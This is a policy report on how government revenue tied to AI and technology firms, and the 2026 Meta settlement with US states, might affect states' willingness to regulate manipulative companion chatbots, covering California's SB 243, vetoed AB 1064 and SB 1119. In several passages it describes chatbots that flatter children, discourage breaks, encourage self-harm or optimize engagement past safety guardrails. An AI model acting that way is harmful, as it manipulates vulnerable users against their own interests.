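Other EU regulators can jointly overrule Ireland's, but few governments outside the EU face a similar check. California relies heavily on income tax from technology workers, and no other state can overrule its regulators. But other US states can sue the same companies under their own laws without waiting for California to finish, which most EU countries can't easily do when Ireland is the lead regulator. A national government that both taxes an AI company and writes the only rules for it faces neither check.

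## How much public revenue depends on AI, and could the share grow?

Ireland collects most of its revenue from technology companies through corporation tax. Elsewhere, governments collect income tax from AI companies' staff and property tax from data centers, take a percentage of chip export revenue, or own shares in the companies. A few governments get a lot of money in these ways, but very little of it depends on how long people talk to chatbots.

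### Income tax on stock pay in California

California's technology companies pay many employees partly in restricted stock units, which are shares that arrive in installments, often monthly or quarterly. The tax system treats each installment's market value on the day it arrives as ordinary wages. The employer usually sells some shares and sends the proceeds to the state and federal governments as stock-pay withholding. If a company's share price rises by 10%, this tax rises by about 10%, even if the company hires nobody.

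Withholding on stock pay at ten large technology companies now brings California roughly $14 billion a year, according to *California Economy and Taxes* (2026), a series of updates from the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser. That is about 13% of the state's income tax withholding, and it accounts for nearly 40% of the growth in withholding so far in 2026. A year earlier, the office had put the share of total withholding at about 10%. Three years before that, it was a little over 6%, according to CalMatters, a nonprofit news site.

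Withholding supplies about 70% of California's income tax revenue, so the $14 billion is about 9% of the total. It is also about 4% of the $351.7 billion budget deal described in *California will tax downloaded software for the first time* (Stan, 2026).

These figures are rough. The office works from companies' financial reports and has to assume how many of their staff live in California. Its 2025 estimate covered 12 companies instead of ten, so the growth rate is approximate too. The AI boom has raised the total, but not all of the $14 billion is due to AI, because the 12 companies included businesses like PayPal and Intuit, which would pay staff in shares even without AI.

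The total doesn't include Anthropic yet. Its initial public offering (IPO) added about $1 billion to the state's withholding in November 2026. Most of that won't recur. Private companies often give staff shares that become taxable only at an IPO, so several years of pay can be taxed at once. Regular withholding on Anthropic's stock pay will follow, and the office expects it to raise the total.

California's May budget revision made no explicit allowance for IPOs by Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX (State of California, *Revenue Estimates*, 2026). One reason was that more private companies now let employees sell shares early, which leaves less untaxed pay for the IPO. Stanciuc (2026), in *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs*, mentions two other reasons. Some shares become taxable when employees receive them, even while the company is private, and rich shareholders can borrow against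 their stock instead of selling it.

### What a crash would cost

When the stock market rises, California collects more tax on profits from share sales, as well as more withholding on stock pay. The state estimates that these capital gains came to $287 billion in 2025, more than double the 2023 figure. In May it calculated that if the market fell by more than 20% during 2026 and stayed down, revenue could be $15 billion to $20 billion below forecast over its budget window, even without a recession.

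In November the Legislative Analyst's Office modeled a worse case in its yearly fiscal outlook, *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026). If the market peaked at the end of 2026 and crashed during 2027, the state would run deficits of more than $30 billion a year, which its reserves and borrowing capacity wouldn't cover. Under the forecast that the office recommends for planning, the deficit is only $2 billion at the end of 2027–28. For the following year, *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) reports a deficit of $15 billion without a crash and $35 billion with one. The crash would therefore add about $20 billion a year to a deficit the state would have anyway.

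Gabe Petek, who heads the office, said that closing even the smaller gap with cuts would mean scrapping essentially every expansion of state services since 2019–20. The alternative would be a new tax bigger than the state's existing one on top earners. Governor Gavin Newsom's last budget relied largely on revenue from the AI boom to put off major cuts to health care.

In May, California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) warned that a repeat of the dot-com bust could leave a $100 billion revenue shortfall. The office has been pessimistic for a while and could be wrong about a crash, but its advice to legislators to treat AI-related revenue as temporary is a useful counterweight inside the state government.

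If the boom ends, it will probably be because investors lose faith in AI's profits, not because of a law on chatbots. But California's exposure to the boom gives opponents of regulation an argument. Kaitlyn Harger, an economist at Chamber of Progress, a think tank funded by technology companies, told CalMatters that the state's safety net "depends on a healthy tech industry". CalMatters presented this as a reason the industry's allies give for not overregulating AI. The argument resembles the warnings in Ohio about lost betting tax. California has nonetheless gone further than other states in trying to regulate AI, including chatbots.

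### Counties that live on data centers

Local dependence can be much greater. Loudoun County, Virginia, outside Washington, has the world's densest concentration of data centers. They provide almost 40% of its tax revenue, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026), and the county expects $1.3 billion from them this year, according to The Bond Buyer's *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (2026). *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), a presentation by the civic group Loudoun Coalition, puts their share at 45% of local taxes and 69% of this year's increase in local taxes. The percentages probably differ because the sources count different kinds of revenue.

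Most of a data center's value is in its equipment, which Loudoun taxes at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, compared with 80.5 cents for real estate. Servers assessed at $100 million therefore bring in $4.15 million a year, while houses assessed at the same amount bring in $805,000. But servers lose value quickly. If their assessed value halves in three years, so does the tax, unless the owner buys new ones. To maintain this revenue, the county has had to keep approving new data centers.

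Homeowners have shared in the gains. Loudoun's real estate tax rate fell from $1.285 per $100 of assessed value in fiscal 2012 to $0.805 in fiscal 2026, according to *Workloads Watts Where They Land* (Rizer, 2025), a slide deck from the county's economic development office. FXBG Advance's *A First Look at Potential Fiscal Impact of Data Centers* reports that Stafford County, also in Virginia, expects its general fund to grow by $163.6 million over five years, with 45% of the growth coming from data centers. Its schools are expected to need another $89.2 million over the same period, so Stafford could come to depend on the industry almost as soon as the revenue arrives.

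Loudoun County depends to an extreme degree on revenue from data centers, but it tightened its rules on them once enough voters objected. The county had long been permissive. In 2000 a zoning official classed data centers as office parks, which let developers build many of them without a public hearing. The county ended this in March 2025 and now requires special approval, according to *Data Centers in Loudoun*, a primer by the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that wants a statewide pause on construction. By then residents were complaining about power use, water use and living next door to the buildings. One retired teacher told Marketplace she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop them.

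Loudoun also lobbied for the industry by supporting an extension of Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers, which cost the state $1.9 billion in the past year. The county collects property tax from the data centers, while the state bears the cost of the exemption. In June 2026 Virginia kept the exemption but approved the first statewide tax in the US on data centers' electricity use (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). The head of Loudoun's chamber of commerce, who opposes the tax, puts the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour (Howard, *Virginia Should Not Balance Its Budget on One Industry*). At that rate, a data center that drew 100 megawatts all year would pay about $9.6 million.

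None of this gives Loudoun much reason to care about manipulative chatbots. The county doesn't regulate them, and a server brings in the same property tax whether it runs a companion chatbot or payroll software. A rule on companion apps would affect the county's budget only if it reduced demand for computing enough that companies bought fewer servers.

### Public stakes in chip and AI companies

In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already promised the company for chipmaking. It paid $20.47 a share, and the price had more than doubled by late January 2026. Intel had suspended its dividend in 2024, so the gain was on paper and couldn't fund public spending unless the government sold shares. Officials may still dislike seeing the stake lose value.

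The government can also earn money from chip exports. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip there if the government received 25%, and in January 2026 his administration imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they pass through the United States. At that rate, $10 billion of sales would bring in $2.5 billion, or about 0.05% of the more than $5 trillion the federal government collected in fiscal 2025.

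The sum is small, but the conflict of interest is unusually direct. The government restricts these exports for national security, and under this arrangement it earns money each time it approves one. That is a reason to worry about export controls, but it has no obvious bearing on how a chatbot treats its users.

Several sovereign wealth funds, which invest public money for their governments, own parts of AI companies. MGX, a state-backed investor in Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI and xAI, and funds from Qatar and Singapore joined a 2025 funding round for Anthropic. Norway's oil fund mostly buys small stakes in listed companies. In mid-2025 it owned about 1.3% of Nvidia, worth roughly $50 billion. If a new rule lowered Nvidia's share price by 1%, the fund would lose about $500 million, but because Norway aims to spend about 3% of the fund each year, its annual budget would lose only about $15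 million.

A fund with a few big stakes has more to lose than Norway's. But Abu Dhabi and Qatar don't write the rules for most of the people who use ChatGPT or Claude.

### How much comes from holding attention?

The $14 billion in California is a single total for all ten companies, whose businesses are very different. Of the companies in the 2025 estimate, Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, while Nvidia and Broadcom sell chips and Apple mainly sells devices. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, nearly all from ads. A figure for how much of the state's withholding comes from Meta and Google would be useful, since their share prices depend most on how much time people spend on their products.

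Chatbot advertising is much newer. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for US users on its free and cheapest paid plans. So far these ads matter more for OpenAI's incentives than for public revenue.

Companion apps bring in far less money. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated in August 2025 that they would take in about $120 million worldwide that year, roughly what Meta took in every five hours. The estimate is more than a year old and covers spending through app stores, not on websites. It also leaves out general-purpose assistants that people use for companionship.

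Payments from Meta to US states under a 2026 settlement are a separate source, which doesn't depend on stock pay at all.

### The revenue at stake in a chatbot rule

A rule affects California's stock-pay withholding by changing what investors expect a company to earn. Let *W* be total withholding on stock pay, *a* the share of it that comes from one company, and *p* the proportion by which a rule lowers that company's share price. If the company goes on granting the same number of shares, the state loses about

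*W* × *a* × *p*

and the losses from different companies add up. If share prices at all ten fall by 1%, the state loses 1% of $14 billion, or $140 million a year. It would lose the same amount if a rule took 5% off a single company that supplied a fifth of the total.

The full cost could be higher because shareholders would also pay less tax on capital gains. If the state's estimate for a 20% market fall scales down proportionally, a lasting market-wide fall of 1% would cost $750 million to $1 billion. It is hard to imagine a chatbot rule causing such a fall, though investors might take one rule as a sign of more to come.

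A rule that covered only companion apps would have little effect on public revenue. If the whole $120 million business were in California and made a 20% profit, closing every companion app in the world would cost the state about $2 million a year in corporation tax, at its rate of 8.84%. California collected $16 million from its tax on guns and ammunition in the last quarter of 2025 alone. Under the same assumptions, the companion business could grow tenfold and still raise less for the state than the gun tax.

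If the rule also covers general-purpose assistants or social media feeds, it applies to Google, Meta and Anthropic, whose share prices directly affect the state's income tax revenue. A finance department therefore has a budgetary reason to oppose a broad law on design that holds attention, but almost none to oppose a narrow law on companion apps. The narrow law would miss most of the people who use AI for companionship.

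### What a tax on the product would change

The incentives differ when a government taxes a product directly, as California does with cannabis. The Legislative Analyst's Office expects the cannabis tax to raise $596 million in 2026–27, less than a twentieth of what the state gets from stock pay. Yet a rule that cut legal cannabis sales by a fifth would cost the state nearly as much in revenue as a 1% fall in technology stock pay.

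| Event | Approximate loss to California per year |
|---|---|
| Every companion app in the world closes | $2 million |
| Legal cannabis sales fall by 1% | $6 million |
| Legal cannabis sales fall by 20% | $119 million |
| Share prices at the ten technology companies fall by 1% | $140 million |
| Share prices at the ten technology companies fall by 10% | $1.4 billion |

California has taken a step toward taxing software in the same way. In May the governor proposed applying sales tax to ready-made software, including programs that customers use over the internet. The state expected about $900 million a year from this, and local governments another $1.1 billion. Stan describes the final deal as a tax on downloads that would raise $900 million for the state. If the tax covers only downloads, it won't apply to most chatbot subscriptions, because the model runs on the company's computers. If it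 also covers online use, the state will get a share of each subscription, but that share won't increase when a subscriber spends more time talking to the chatbot.

A "token tax" would tie public revenue to AI use. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and companies that sell access to a model often charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, call for research on a surcharge on this usage. The tax would cover only final consumers, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. The cloud companies that run the models would count the tokens and report the tax due. If their count failed, officials would use average usage for that kind of model, and if that failed too, they would inspect the model itself.

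Irwin and colleagues want the tax because governments could enforce it and because it would raise money in the countries where people use AI, not just where companies host it. They aren't writing about manipulative design, but a rule against such design could reduce the tax's revenue. If ten million people each used $2 worth of taxable tokens a month on companion chatbots, a 10% tax would raise $24 million a year. If the government then required chatbots to let people go when they say goodbye, and use fell by a fifth, it would lose $4.8 million a year, even if no one cancelled a subscription.

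Like cigarette duty, the tax might also discourage use, because long conversations would cost the company more, giving it less reason to prolong them.

### Would a state funded by AI still need its citizens?

AI's share of public revenue could grow simply because other revenue shrinks. Most governments rely heavily on taxing people's work. If AI does more of that work, wages become a smaller part of the economy and there is less to tax. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise from labor taxes, as a share of GDP:

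(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* measures how strongly the taxable labor base shrinks in response to tax. With *α* at 0.4 and *ε* at 0.5, the limit is about 46% of GDP. If *α* rises to 0.8, the limit drops to 18%. The values of *α* and *ε* are invented, and no government taxes at the limit, but the example shows how sharply the main source of public money could shrink as capital's share grows.

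In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI supplied the revenue and did the work, governments could neglect people with few consequences for themselves. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar case in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They warn that powerful institutions will stop investing in people once people no longer make those institutions rich, even if nobody intends this.

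Both works rely on the "resource curse", the idea that countries with a lot of oil often end up with worse government. A ruler funded by oil doesn't have to bargain with taxpayers, so citizens have less power to demand a say. Irwin and colleagues repeat this argument but claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich by world standards and spend a lot on their citizens. They fit the theory better as countries whose citizens receive benefits but have little political power.

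Political scientists disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-exporting states tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, some from 1800, and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on who gets the profits, and AI's profits currently go mostly to private shareholders.

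Norway is the usual counterexample, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. Today's democracies would likewise have elections and courts in place before AI revenue arrived. Retired people are another problem for the theory, because politicians court them for their votes even though they do little paid work and pay less income tax than workers. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that institutions need people to run and defend them, and that AI may take over those jobs too. That is possible, but it is a much bigger claim than one about tax revenue.

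Current figures are also far below those of an oil state. Oil supplied about 60% of the Saudi government's revenue in 2024, while stock pay at the ten technology companies is about 4% of California's budget. But California's revenue is already somewhat less tied to ordinary work, because a growing share of it comes from taxing a small number of people. In late 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office found that employment across the state was essentially flat and total pay was growing by only about 2% a year, yet income tax withholding was growing by about 8%, even excluding the technology companies' stock pay.

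AI also differs from oil in who buys it. An oil state can sell nearly all its oil abroad, while a state that taxed consumer AI sales at home would depend on domestic users. That would give the government some reason to care whether its people have money to spend. But if the revenue came from time spent with chatbots, the state could profit from citizens who were lonely and out of work, as long as they stayed online.

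## Could the 2026 Meta settlement make states dependent on social media?

Since the fall of 2026, most US states have had a new source of technology money, a legal settlement rather than a tax or a shareholding. Meta agreed to pay them about $12 billion, and possibly $5 billion more, to end claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to hook children and teenagers. The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) called it the largest state consumer protection settlement with a single company outside the tobacco settlements of the 1990s. Tobacco money once led states to side with Philip Morris in court, and Meta's money might have a similar effect.

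The states sued Meta in October 2023, and the trial opened in a federal court in Oakland on August 18, 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, had just begun to testify when the two sides signed a deal on August 25. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved it the next day, and it took effect on August 27. Before Meta pays a state, a court must also enter a separate judgment for that state. Meta denies any wrongdoing.

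### What Meta has to change

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18. By default, Meta must limit them to two hours a day and lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either limit. It must also block notifications overnight and during school hours, hide like counts, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalized.

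The settlement's protections for teenagers have some large gaps. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), a marketing news site's account of the signed documents, notes that messaging and videos of 22 minutes or longer don't count toward the two-hour daily limit. Autoplay stays on unless a teenager or parent turns it off. The time limits last only five years unless Meta's rivals adopt similar ones.

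### Why the reported totals differ

News reports put the settlement's total at either $17.1 billion or $18 billion. PPC Land added up the agreement's payment schedule. The states are due ten guaranteed installments of about $1.17 billion each, or $11.66 billion in all. Another $459 million settles separate claims that Facebook shared users' private information, and $75 million covers legal costs, which brings the guaranteed money to $12.19 billion. A further $5.02 billion is conditional, for a total of $17.2 billion, close to the states' figure of $17.1 billion.

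Meta puts the figure at about $18 billion. It counts Texas as a participant, while the signed agreement lists Texas only as a state that may still join. Including Texas could explain the difference, but if Texas received as much per resident as California, its share would be about twice that difference.

California is due between $1.5 billion and $2.2 billion. The first payment was due in September 2026 and the second is due in January 2027, so the tenth falls in January 2035, although officials describe the payments as lasting ten years. If the time limits expire in early 2032, the last three guaranteed payments will arrive after Meta is free to drop the limits.

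### The states outside the deal

Forty-seven states, Washington, D.C., and three territories signed the settlement. Eastman (2026), in *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*, quotes Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, calling it a "weak payoff attempt". Florida can still join, but it will have trouble negotiating a better deal. If Meta settles with another state before trial in the next two years and pays it more per resident, Meta has to pay all the other states the same extra amount per resident, up to about $5 billion in total. An extra $10 for each Floridian would cost Meta about $230 million in Florida and nearly $3 billion elsewhere. To do much better, Florida would probably have to win at trial.

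New Mexico had already done that. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of state consumer law and imposed $375 million in penalties. On August 6 a court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to repair the harm, and capped under-18s' accounts at 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. If both awards stand, New Mexico will get roughly $440 per resident, compared with about $40 guaranteed in California. The states that settled avoided the risk of losing, and their default time limit is stricter than New Mexico's cap, but they may have given up a lot of money.

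### Do the payments depend on use?

The guaranteed installments are fixed dollar amounts, which is the most important difference from the tobacco settlement. If California passed a law that cut teenagers' time on Instagram by 10%, its yearly payment would still be $154 million. A formula like the one in the tobacco settlement would reduce that payment by about $15 million.

| Term | Tobacco settlement (1998) | Meta settlement (2026) |
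|---|---|---|
| Length | Every year, with no end date | Ten payments, the last in January 2035 |
| If people use the product less | Payments fall almost in proportion | Guaranteed payments stay the same |
| Inflation | Adds at least 3% a year | No increase |
| Competitors | States can lose money if rivals outside the deal gain market share | States can gain about $5 billion if three rivals accept similar limits |
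| Spending | Legislatures can use it for anything | The agreement suggests uses, and states' own rules differ |
| Claims the states gave up | Past conduct, and future claims for the cost of treating smokers | Known and unknown claims arising from the alleged conduct |
| Bonds backed by future payments | Governments in 17 states had sold them by April 2003 | No known sales |

PPC Land's account mentions no clause that lets Meta suspend payments if it gets into financial trouble, and none that allows or forbids a state to sell its future installments. A sale would matter less than it did with tobacco because Meta's payments are fixed. Investors who bought them would worry about Meta going bankrupt, but unlike tobacco bondholders, they wouldn't lose money if people used the product less.

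The states gave up a broad set of claims, but the exceptions are also broad. States can still bring criminal, tax, environmental and most antitrust cases. They also kept the right to pursue certain investigations of Meta that Colorado's attorney general listed in a letter the day before the judgment. Individuals can still sue, as can school districts and cities that already have cases pending. The agreement also allows for new legislation, which is one way to earn the conditional money.

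### Extra money for limiting Meta's rivals

To get the other $5 billion, states need Snap, TikTok and YouTube all to accept equivalent limits on teenagers' time, along with age checks and at least five years of independent audits. Each company can do this by signing a commitment, complying with a law that requires these measures, or adopting them voluntarily and being certified by an auditor. Any of the three that makes more than $10 billion a year in profit must also owe the state at least as much as Meta's conditional payments, though a group of states can meet this payment condition together. If these conditions aren't met within ten years, Meta keeps the money.

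About $662 million for California depends on these conditions. For Washington, the amount is $112 million, according to OPB's *Washington to receive $227M in Meta settlement to protect children’s mental health* (2026). A state that cared only about money would therefore want a strict law on TikTok, the opposite of what fiscal dependence usually predicts. Such laws may also be easier to defend now, since a federal judge ruled on August 5 that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech.

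Meta has publicly urged its rivals to join, even though it could cost Meta $5 billion if they do. A teenager locked out of Instagram can open TikTok, so Meta has an obvious commercial reason to want both apps locked at the same time. The health argument is also sound, as it was for the tobacco settlement's protection against cheaper rivals, because a limit on one company does little good if its customers move to another.

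The conditional money could still distort what states ask for. States get it for matching Meta's terms and receive nothing extra for going further. If a state accepted excellent design changes from YouTube without a payment, it could lose its extra money from Meta, so its attorney general has a reason to insist on cash. A state that settles with a rival on easier terms must also loosen Meta's terms.

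### Small sums for the states and for Meta

California's guaranteed $154 million a year is about 0.04% of its budget. A 1% fall in share prices at its ten big technology companies would reduce the state's income tax revenue from stock pay by nearly as much. Its ordinary taxes therefore give it a much stronger interest in Meta's success than the settlement does. The $1.17 billion a year for all participating states is about a sixth of what states expected from tobacco settlements in fiscal 2026.

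Meta takes in that much from advertising in less than two days. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $59.4 billion from ads and made a $15.8 billion profit. It expected to record about $10 billion of the settlement as an expense in the third quarter. Federal taxpayers may bear some of the cost, because the states must report at least half of the money as restitution and remediation, which companies can generally deduct from taxable income. Deducting half of the guaranteed total at the 21% federal rate would save Meta about $1.3 billion in tax.

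Like Philip Morris in 2003, Meta faces lawsuits from plaintiffs other than the states, and a big enough verdict could threaten its payments to the states. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), a statement from a privacy group, notes that thousands of cases by individuals and school districts continue. In March a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube together. If Meta alone had to pay 2,500 such awards, it would owe $15 billion, about what it made in one quarter. School districts could win far more than individuals, so a verdict large enough to put the states' payments at risk can't be ruled out, but it would have to be enormous.

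### What states plan to do with the money

The agreement lists suitable uses, including crisis phone lines, after-school programs, outdoor activities and phone-free zones in schools, but how each state spends the money depends largely on its own law. Hughes (2026) reports in *Meta settlement to fund states' consumer protection efforts* that most of the money will go to consumer protection funds. In states where these funds pay for the attorney general's lawsuits, Meta's money could help finance future cases against technology companies.

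Other states have fewer restrictions. Wyoming's share will probably go into its general fund, according to WyoFile, a local news site. Minnesota expects between $214 million and $307 million. *How Minnesota could spend its $200 million Meta settlement* (Van Oot, 2026) explains that this money will also go into the general fund, available for any purpose, unless lawmakers reserve it. California's money is for preventing or repairing the harm social media does to young people, but the legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of it.

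Lawmakers from both parties in Minnesota want to hire more school counselors. That is a sensible response to the harm, but counselors will still need salaries after January 2035, and parks and after-school programs have running costs too. Washington State shows how settlement money can become part of an ordinary budget. KIRO 7's *Wash. Attorney General plans to transfer $30 million from Meta settlement* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Nick Brown, plans to transfer the money to the legislature in January 2027 to protect youth programs from cuts. The transfer would cover less than 1% of the state's projected $4 billion shortfall. Brown warned lawmakers not to use the money to create programs that would need continuing funds.

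People who run those programs will need Meta's payments if they ignore his advice. But unlike a charity funded by gambling machines, a youth program paid from a fixed installment has no financial reason to oppose limits on Meta's products. When the payments run out, its supporters might instead press for another lawsuit or a tax.

Iowa plans to pay some of its money to consumers as restitution, and Minnesota's attorney general is exploring the same idea. Money paid this way would not create dependence, since no agency would come to rely on it. In *States must publicly track and show how they spend Meta’s settlement money*, Richard Sill (2026) of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, calls for states to publish how they spend their shares. Without such records, nobody could tell whether the money paid for new programs or replaced existing funding.

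### Has the money made states more lenient?

It is too early to know, but there is little sign of it so far. Massachusetts could receive up to $516 million, and its lawmakers were still considering further restrictions on social media when the deal was announced. In *$17 billion Meta settlement lands in hotbed of debate*, Smith and Lisinski (2026) thought the settlement would intensify the debate over those restrictions. In Minnesota, the two legislators who told Axios how they would spend the money have both sponsored bills on social media safety.

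Some states had been slow to act even without money from Meta. GeekWire's *Washington to receive up to $339M in landmark $17B settlement* notes that Washington's legislature had failed for two years to pass limits like those in the agreement. Anyone who blames the settlement for future inaction will have to rule out whatever stopped the legislature before.

A more plausible danger than dependence is complacency, with lawmakers treating the problem as solved because Meta has promised to change. EPIC says Meta's use of personal data still needs attention, and the time limits may expire in five years. Calvert is more sympathetic, describing the settlement as a compromise in which nobody gets everything they wanted.

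States are also still pursuing other platforms. In May 2026, The Islands' Sounder, a local newspaper, reported that attorneys general, including Washington's, were continuing investigations and lawsuits against companies such as Meta and TikTok. In August, by contrast, the federal Justice Department asked a court to end a 2019 order on children's privacy after TikTok paid $400 million. The timing alone doesn't show that the payment bought the request, but the request deserves an explanation.

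None of the conditional money depends on limiting AI chatbots. Under the agreement, the list of rivals that must accept limits can grow to include new social media companies, but it excludes products that are mainly chatbots, however many teenagers use them. If teenagers who reach their two-hour limit on Instagram switch to a companion chatbot, Meta's payments to the states will stay the same.

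## How have governments that profit from AI treated manipulative chatbots?

If AI revenue makes governments lenient, we would expect those with the most revenue to lose to regulate chatbots later or less strictly. We would also expect their officials to sometimes cite revenue as a reason for leniency, as British ministers did over betting machines. California is the obvious test case because it collects about $14 billion a year from stock pay at ten technology companies. It was one of the first states to regulate companion chatbots, but the governor vetoed a much stricter bill on the day its first law passed.

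### A law and a veto on the same day

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), on October 13, 2025. It covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which can include general-purpose assistants as well as apps like Replika. Companies must tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They also need a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who raise these subjects to crisis services. If a company knows a user is under 18, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

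California's chatbot law doesn't limit how a chatbot holds attention. Legislators removed an early provision that would have restricted unpredictable rewards like those of slot machines. They also removed a requirement for outside audits after what TechNet, a technology trade group, called "industry engagement", in a letter reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

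The vetoed bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviors. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists these behaviors, which include encouraging self-harm, putting validation of the user ahead of the facts or the child's safety, and optimizing engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. The Assembly passed the final version 60–8 and the Senate 31–6.

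Newsom's only objection in his veto message was that the bill was so broad it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on chatbots for minors. He wrote that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely, called the behavior the bill targeted "abhorrent", and promised to work on another bill in 2026. He didn't mention revenue, jobs or companies leaving the state.

The objection had some merit, because a language model can produce almost any text in some conversation. A company would therefore have struggled to show that its chatbot was incapable of a listed behavior. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, replied that it would still have allowed educational tools, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

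### Was there a fiscal motive?

The legislative papers on AB 1064 mention fiscal pressure, but this probably meant the cost of running the program rather than lost tax revenue. The bill's supporters wrote that Bauer-Kahan had narrowed it "in response to the state's current fiscal challenges", and an earlier version would have created a state board to set standards for children's AI. The final cost estimate included up to about $500,000 for the Department of Justice and court time at about $10,500 a day, but no lost tax revenue. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), which examined the next year's bill, also considered only costs to the attorney general and the courts.

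Such estimates focus on what a bill costs agencies and courts, so they would probably miss any loss of income tax. They reveal little about Newsom's reasoning. But they do show that nobody used an official revenue estimate against the bill, whereas the British Treasury published one for the £2 stake limit.

CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, made an economic argument for the veto, saying the bill would "thwart innovation" and harm the adoption of AI. Its coalition also said that some companies would have to decide whether to keep operating in California, which a governor could easily see as a threat to tax revenue. Newsom came closest to expressing that concern when he signed SB 243. In the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025), he said the state could "continue to lead in AI and technology"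 if it did so responsibly, but also that children's safety was "not for sale".

Three months after the veto, Newsom credited the AI boom in his budget with a $42 billion windfall over three years, according to Capitol Weekly's *Newsom betting big on AI*. The article quotes the legislator Jacqui Irwin: "the state budget is at the mercy of the stock market". Irwin had voted for AB 1064, so a politician can worry about the state's exposure to the stock market and still support a strict rule.

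There is more evidence of lobbying. Technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months opposing California's proposals, according to an advocacy group's count reported in Salem Interactive Media's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Common Sense Media had sponsored the bill, so it was not neutral, but the lobbyists had asked for the veto.

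### What California passed in 2026

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots. Other child safety groups objected to a company writing its own rules, and the sponsors put the measure on hold. Legislators used its framework for a new bill, SB 1119, which they named for Adam Raine. He had talked to ChatGPT for months before he took his own life at 16. OpenAI supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Several trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. The Senate passed it 39–0, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 10.

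SB 1119 limits features that hold attention. From July 2027, minors can use a companion chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, with push notifications and memory of earlier conversations turned off, unless a parent changes these settings. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, flattering a child excessively, or presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. Researchers have found similar tactics in companion apps. The law does little for adults, although a company that doesn't check users' ages must apply most of the children's protections to everyone.

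Between the bill's July hearing and the final vote, legislators reduced the industry's costs and legal risk but made the rules that reduce use tougher. They dropped punitive damages and replaced yearly audits with one every two years, with the first due by 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which probably include every independent companion app, don't need audits until 2032. Legislators kept the time limits despite TechNet's objections, made the rule on notifications stricter, and added measures against chatbots that express romantic interest in a child or encourage a child to rely on them for emotional support.

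Fines under the law can reach $15,000 per child for an intentional violation. The money goes to the office of the prosecutor who brings the case, or to a law enforcement fund if the attorney general brings it. Prosecutors therefore have a financial reason to enforce the law, but no financial reason to want children to use chatbots more.

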